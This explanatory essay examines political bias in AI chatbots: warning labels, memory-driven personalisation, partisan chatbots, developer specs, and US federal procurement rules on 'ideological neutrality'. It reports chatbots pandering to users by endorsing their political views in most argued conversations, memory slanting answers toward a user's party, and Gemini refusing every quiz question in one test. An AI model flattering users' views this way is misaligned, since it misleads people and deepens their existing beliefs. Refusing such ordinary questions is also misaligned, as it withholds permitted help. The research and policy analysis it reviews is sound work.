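*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) gave 2,610 people the same flattering chatbot with different banners, one of which said that it might agree with users "even when you are wrong". The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot, but not how much it influenced them.

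People are harder to persuade when they are told that a chatbot is biased against their party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct 2,144 Americans on economic questions on which most academic economists agree, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the opposing party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Of the participants who saw it, 22.1% gave up their mistaken belief completely, compared with 34.4% of those who did not. Participants who saw the warning also wrote more, argued more and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

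In an ecosystem of openly partisan chatbots, a label would help a liberal teacher resist a conservative chatbot's slant on vouchers, but it would also make her more likely to reject an accurate correction from it. If she avoided the chatbot, the label would have discouraged the comparison that the design depends on. Her conservative brother, who chose the chatbot because it was conservative, would learn little from the label and might not become any more careful. That is a guess, since neither experiment told people that a chatbot they had chosen shared their views. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their disclosure worked less well on people who already supported the policy, but it revealed a hidden aim, whereas the brother already knows the chatbot's outlook.

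### How one assistant becomes many

People can get different political answers without choosing a partisan chatbot, because a general chatbot may adapt to what it has stored about them. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, measured this in its pre-election audit of 160 ChatGPT users. The researchers asked participants about their politics but never passed the replies to ChatGPT, so its only information about their views was its own record of them. A browser extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the repeats showed how much its answers varied when the memory setting stayed the same.

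With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. Two answers differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more when only one was given with memory on than when both were given under the same setting. That is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale the two AI judges used. Turning memory on moved 19% of answers at least a point closer to the user's party and 14% at least a point further away.

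Democrats' answers moved by 0.11 standard deviations and Republicans' by 0.08, although the Republican result alone could be due to chance. The largest change was in voting advice for Democrats (0.24) and in local election news for Republicans (0.31). ChatGPT's sources and tone stayed much the same, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. The slant also appeared in a count that didn't rely on AI judges. With memory on, the share of Democrats' answers that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48%.

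In the audit, only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation, both with memory on. A user looking for open partisanship would therefore almost always have found none, and would have needed a second account to see that her neighbour's answers leaned another way. In this sense one assistant had become many slightly different ones, without the labels that supporters of an ecosystem of chatbots with different values want.

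These preliminary numbers may change, and the effect is small. The researchers also didn't measure whether it changed anyone's opinion or vote. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that researchers on another project about election answers also thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

Personalisation can be much stronger when users reveal their politics and argue. Fortune (2025) reports that in an MIT study of election answers, statements such as "I am a Democrat" changed models' replies to varying degrees. Users may not need to state their politics, since *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) shows that models can often work out a person's party from ordinary online posts.

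In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play users with five political outlooks and three tones, from sympathetic to confrontational. These simulated users argued about immigration, vaccines and elections with ChatGPT and, in a repeat of the test, with Grok. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots came to endorse the user's original view in 60–90% of conversations. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims. The effect was strongest with extreme and confrontational users.

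The simulated users had instructions to persuade the chatbot and to stop once they thought they had succeeded, so the figure is better evidence about determined arguers than about a parent with a question on vouchers. The Princeton questions were mostly plain, which may explain why the changes there were so much smaller. A chatbot could give a nearly neutral answer by default and still agree with both the teacher and her brother after ten minutes of argument.

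Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the person they were trying to persuade, but this added only 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, so tailoring the arguments hardly mattered when the conclusion was fixed. The greater risk seems to be that a chatbot changes the conclusion to suit the user, and so strengthens whatever view each person already has. In *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, Joshi (2024) calls the possible result a "filter bubble of one" and doubts that companies will find it profitable to challenge their customers.

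### What defenders of like-minded chatbots reply

One reply is that people accept corrections more readily from their own side. If a conservative chatbot tells conservatives that a claim about vouchers is false, they can't dismiss it as liberal propaganda. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results offer some support, because people resisted a chatbot they believed opposed their party. But this shows only that people resist a perceived opponent, not that they trust a like-minded source more than a neutral one.

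He and colleagues tested the idea more directly. In their first experiment, 412 people rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, then checked them with both the left-leaning and the right-leaning chatbot. When a chatbot correctly called a headline false, trust fell by 0.78 points on average, and how close people felt to the chatbot politically made no difference. When a chatbot correctly called a headline true, trust rose by 0.93 points. Closeness mattered here only if the headline favoured the other side, and the clearest difference was that chatbots people saw as moderately close raised trust more than those they saw as distant. So like-minded chatbots can correct their users, but in this experiment opposing ones did it nearly as well.

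Credibility also makes errors more harmful. In the same experiment, when a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. The chatbots made few such errors because He and colleagues told both to consult fact-checking sites where possible, though the right-leaning one was still slightly less accurate. A commercial partisan chatbot might not have that instruction.

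A chatbot on the user's side politically might do more good by disagreeing with them about policy. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 took on a party identity and argued for or against the participant's position. Conversations reduced polarisation when the chatbot broke expectations, either by disagreeing with a participant from its own side or by agreeing with one from the other side. A conservative chatbot that sometimes argued against vouchers could therefore make its users less hostile to liberals. But the users would have to keep talking to it, and Rathje and colleagues found that people prefer chatbots that don't challenge them.

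Defenders also point out that people already choose their media. WashU's *Where Americans get and trust political information* notes a long line of research on people who select and accept information that fits their existing beliefs. It would be unfair to compare partisan chatbots with an imaginary public that reads everything. However, existing partisan media also have effects. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that Fox News's arrival persuaded 3 to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Chatbots may have more influence than an article with the same slant. Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

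At the 2025 Hoover Institution meeting, several participants accepted the risk of echo chambers because they thought it would be worse for a few companies to impose their political beliefs on everyone. That argument depends on how people divide among the chatbots. If 70% still use the same one, its developer keeps most of its influence, however many alternatives exist. If people divide by party instead, no company dominates, but the teacher and her brother will each hear mostly their own side of the voucher debate.

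## Who decides what is neutral, and who can check

Whichever design a developer chooses, somebody has to make a political decision about school vouchers. With representative feedback, the manager who recruits the raters decides whether to sample all American adults or only parents. With a consensus assistant, the researcher who defines the sides decides whether a home-schooling family that fears government inspectors counts as a third side or as ordinary opponents of vouchers.

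When people can choose among chatbots with different values, the builder of a Catholic chatbot decides what it presents as the Catholic view of school vouchers. Whoever runs the menu of chatbots decides which one a parent sees first. Sorting the menu by popularity would help the most popular chatbot stay on top, even though it looks impartial. The parent makes the final choice, but only among the chatbots on the menu.

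### What the developers have written down

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells ChatGPT to be objective by default and not to steer users with an agenda. OpenAI's platform-level rules take priority over instructions from developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions take priority over users' instructions. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists who can change each rule in an early 2025 version of the spec. The objective point of view was a user-level default, so a parent could override it by asking for the case for vouchers. The ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views was not among the user-level rules, so a campaigner could get a speech in favour of vouchers but not messages designed to manipulate a particular group of voters.

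Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, which is close to Stray's idea of neutrality. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and not volunteer political opinions. Users can ask for the best case for one side, and businesses that build on Claude can change the defaults. For example, a debating app could have Claude argue only against vouchers.

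Google says its Gemini app should give an overview of several perspectives on contested topics unless the user asks for a particular one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. These similar aims don't produce the same behaviour. When Brookings gave chatbots its political quizzes, Gemini refused every question, however often the researchers repeated it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the previous version, while most of the others answered after one or two reminders.

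xAI says that it wants Grok to seek the truth, which leaves open who decides when Grok has found it. Brookings describes what happened in July 2025 when a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the version released the next day named low birth rates instead.

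OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta come closest to the consensus assistant, because each describes a single chatbot with a balanced default. But their stated aims don't commit them to asking supporters and opponents of vouchers whether they accept the answer, so the companies' own staff mostly judge what is balanced. OpenAI's experiments with public input add some representative feedback. Grok is more like a value-specific chatbot, though it isn't labeled as one. OpenAI and Anthropic also let other companies change the defaults, so a range of chatbots with different values can be built on their models.

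### The American order on "ideological neutrality"

The United States government has set its own standard, as a customer. President Trump signed an executive order on 23 July 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
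- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

The exception at the end could allow a chatbot openly built to defend vouchers. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about such judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The word "intentionally" leaves another gap. If a chatbot argues against vouchers only because its raters disliked them, it is hardly neutral, but nobody slanted it on purpose.

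In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how agencies should apply the order and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They can also ask for system prompts, details of content filters, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

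Suppose the Department of Education buys a chatbot to answer parents' questions. The four basic items might include nothing about its answers on vouchers. OMB suggests that models for public use may need more documentation, so the department could ask the vendor to test the chatbot with mirrored requests for and against vouchers. But the vendor would then be evaluating its own product. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for allowing this kind of self-evaluation and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies only have to add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

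A vendor may also know little about the model it sells. Many government suppliers resell another company's model or build it into a larger product, and OMB accepts that they will have less information than the developer. This problem would be common in an ecosystem of chatbots, where a builder using another company's model could disclose its own changes but would depend on the developer for any other information.

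Federal agencies have since written the principles into their contracts in different ways. The Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory rules for its purchases in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, took longer and changed its mind. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from March, repeated the ban on intentional partisan judgements but left out the exception for judgements the user can see. The draft could therefore have excluded an openly conservative chatbot that the order would allow.

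Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a revised draft of the GSA's AI clause (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The "unbiased AI principles" were one of the disputed points. The final version mostly drops that term and the ban on partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government can run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend use of the model at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, the contractor pays removal costs of up to 25% of the affected order.

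The Pentagon kept the original principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that a 20 October memo gives Pentagon buyers three templates, one each for choosing what a vendor must disclose, telling vendors which documents to send, and writing the contract itself. Officials can adapt the wording to each purchase. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, warns that officials could apply such broad language unevenly, which could put off smaller companies.

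At the start of December 2026, the order was still in place, and no single contract wording applied across the government. The GSA clause has applied to new solicitations since 19 October as a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's normal rules, while formal rulemaking continues separately (Legal 500, *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause*, 2026). OMB's guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate AI companies, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is unclear what form the party's AI policy will take.

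### Whether a government can define neutrality

Critics object that a government takes a side when it defines neutrality. Brookings describes the order as pressure to build conservative values into chatbots "under the guise of neutrality". The order's text partly supports this objection, because the only dogma it names is DEI, which conservatives oppose. Its description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. OMB left out the words "such as DEI" when it restated the neutrality principle, but its guidance still implements the same order.

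A balanced answer on school vouchers would show the difficulty. Some opponents argue that vouchers deepen racial segregation, and they may describe this as systemic racism. An official could call a paragraph presenting that argument ideological, although omitting the argument would misrepresent these opponents. The order has no matching example that would make an official suspicious of the paragraph in favor of vouchers, even if that paragraph were based on parents' religious duty. A later president could keep the same clause and name a conservative idea as the dogma.

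GSA's milder clause reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration could interpret even the demand for accuracy and objectivity to suit its politics. But he expects the shorter clause to do much less harm than the drafts.

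The main reply is that a buyer may set terms. A tax office doesn't want a chatbot that lectures callers about tax policy, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. Even under the order, the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. This is a good defence of rules for chatbots that government employees use at work, but it is weaker if a developer finds it cheapest to change one model for all its customers, because the government's terms would then affect what parents read at home. A separate system prompt for government users would avoid much of this problem.

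A ruling on a different order suggests how far the government's power as a buyer extends. In March 2026 Trump ordered agencies to bar contractors from "racially discriminatory DEI activities". A federal judge in Maryland refused to block the order in October, partly because it covered only work done under the contract. National Law Review's *Plaintiffs Voluntarily Dismiss Challenge to EO 14398* adds that he thought punishing a contractor for speech outside the contract might well be unconstitutional. If the same reasoning applied to AI, an agency could require the chatbot it buys to give a balanced answer about vouchers, but it would have a weak legal case for punishing the company over what its public chatbot tells parents.

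The judge also thought that the phrase about DEI activities might have violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech if it had stood alone. Arnold & Porter's *DEI-Fined* (2026) explains that the order survived because it defined the phrase as intentional discrimination, which was already illegal. The AI order's phrase "ideological dogmas" has no such established legal meaning, which might make that order easier to challenge. However, the ruling did not concern AI, and the plaintiffs dropped their case two weeks later.

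At the Hoover Institution meeting in 2025, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh said that a law requiring every chatbot to be neutral would probably violate the First Amendment. He also said that most AI output would probably be protected even when it was wrong, unless it was libellous. Fisher and colleagues point to the 2024 NetChoice decision, in which the Supreme Court treated companies' choices about moderating content as protected speech. The cases concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority held that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance.

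The decision doesn't settle whether a chatbot's political answers are protected speech. The court sent both cases back to lower courts, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a choice a company leaves to an AI system is still the company's expression. A developer that writes detailed rules for political answers has a stronger claim to protection than one that can't explain why its chatbot opposes vouchers.

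A public authority can also act without imposing a definition of neutrality. In October 2025, about a week before the parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to stop their chatbots from giving it. The authority had tested four chatbots against the country's established online voting guides. In more than half of cases, the chatbots ranked either the radical-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA first, even when another party fitted the voter's views better. The authority checked whether voters were given the party that matched their views, which is easier to defend than judging whether an answer on vouchers is balanced.

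### What an outsider can check

A parent who doesn't trust the developer or the government needs evidence from somebody else. The available means of checking suit the three designs unequally:

| Means of checking | Representative feedback | Consensus assistant | Ecosystem of chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published system prompt | Very little, because ratings act through training | Whether it has an instruction to give both sides | A chatbot's outlook, if it comes from a prompt |
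| Political nutrition label | Who the raters were, if the developer reports it honestly | Which sides the developer recognises | How the chatbots' leanings differ |
| Public test set | Whether a slant remains after training | Whether both sides approve, if people from each side rate the answers | Whether answers match the label |
| Audit of the app | Whether different users get the same answer | Whether balance survives memory and long chats | What users of each chatbot actually read |

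Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts of their consumer chatbots. The published prompts are most useful when a company changes them, as the New York Times showed when it reran its questions with Grok's successive prompts. A prompt that doesn't mention vouchers doesn't show that the chatbot has no view on them, since training could have given it one. Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

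The political nutrition label that Fisher and colleagues propose would break a chatbot's politics down into parts, such as economic and social leanings or attitudes to the establishment, instead of giving one score. It would also list possible sources of bias, including the training data and the make-up of the teams that built, rated and tested the model. Each country and language could need its own label. The researchers leave open whether governments, companies or users should decide what the label includes.

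Food labels work because laboratories agree on how to measure sugar, but a chatbot's measured political slant depends on the test used. A useful label would also need scores for individual issues, because a chatbot that leans liberal overall may lean the other way on vouchers, as Stray and colleagues found. If a government made the label compulsory, the First Amendment might again be an obstacle. The Supreme Court has let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising, but companies would surely argue that a slant score is controversial.

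Public test sets let others repeat a measurement. Brookings put the individual answers of the chatbots it tested online, and criticised OpenAI for not giving outsiders a way to reproduce its test of political bias. But a developer can train its chatbot to do well on published questions. Under GSA's March draft, the government would have run its own tests without having to disclose the questions or methods, so a vendor accused of bias might have had no way to find out whether the test was fair. A tester could publish the method and some of the questions, and withhold enough new ones to detect a chatbot that had merely learnt the published ones.

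Tests also have to cover the product people use, since Convovo's results through the programming interface differed from those in the consumer apps. Brookings used the ordinary chat windows and switched memory off where it could. This makes the chatbots easier to compare but doesn't show what a regular user sees, and Brookings notes that single questions don't show how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation. The Princeton audit worked through volunteers' own accounts, so it is the better way to find out whether the teacher and her brother get different answers about vouchers.

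Such audits are slow and need volunteers, and a company can make them harder by changing its app. Government buyers have more power because they can require access by contract. GSA's draft clause would have required contractors to provide tools for running automated tests on the system that government employees actually use, and the final version keeps the government's right to test. Independent researchers have no such contract. They may not see the government's results either, because the draft allowed the government to share them with the contractor but did not require the government to publish them.

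Representative feedback is the hardest design to verify, because the same answer about vouchers could come from a balanced group of raters or from a good system prompt written by a few employees. An auditor would need the recruitment records, the instructions to raters and the method of combining their ratings. OMB's lists of documents don't mention the raters' politics. Fisher and colleagues' label would describe the raters, but nobody outside the company could confirm the description without those records.
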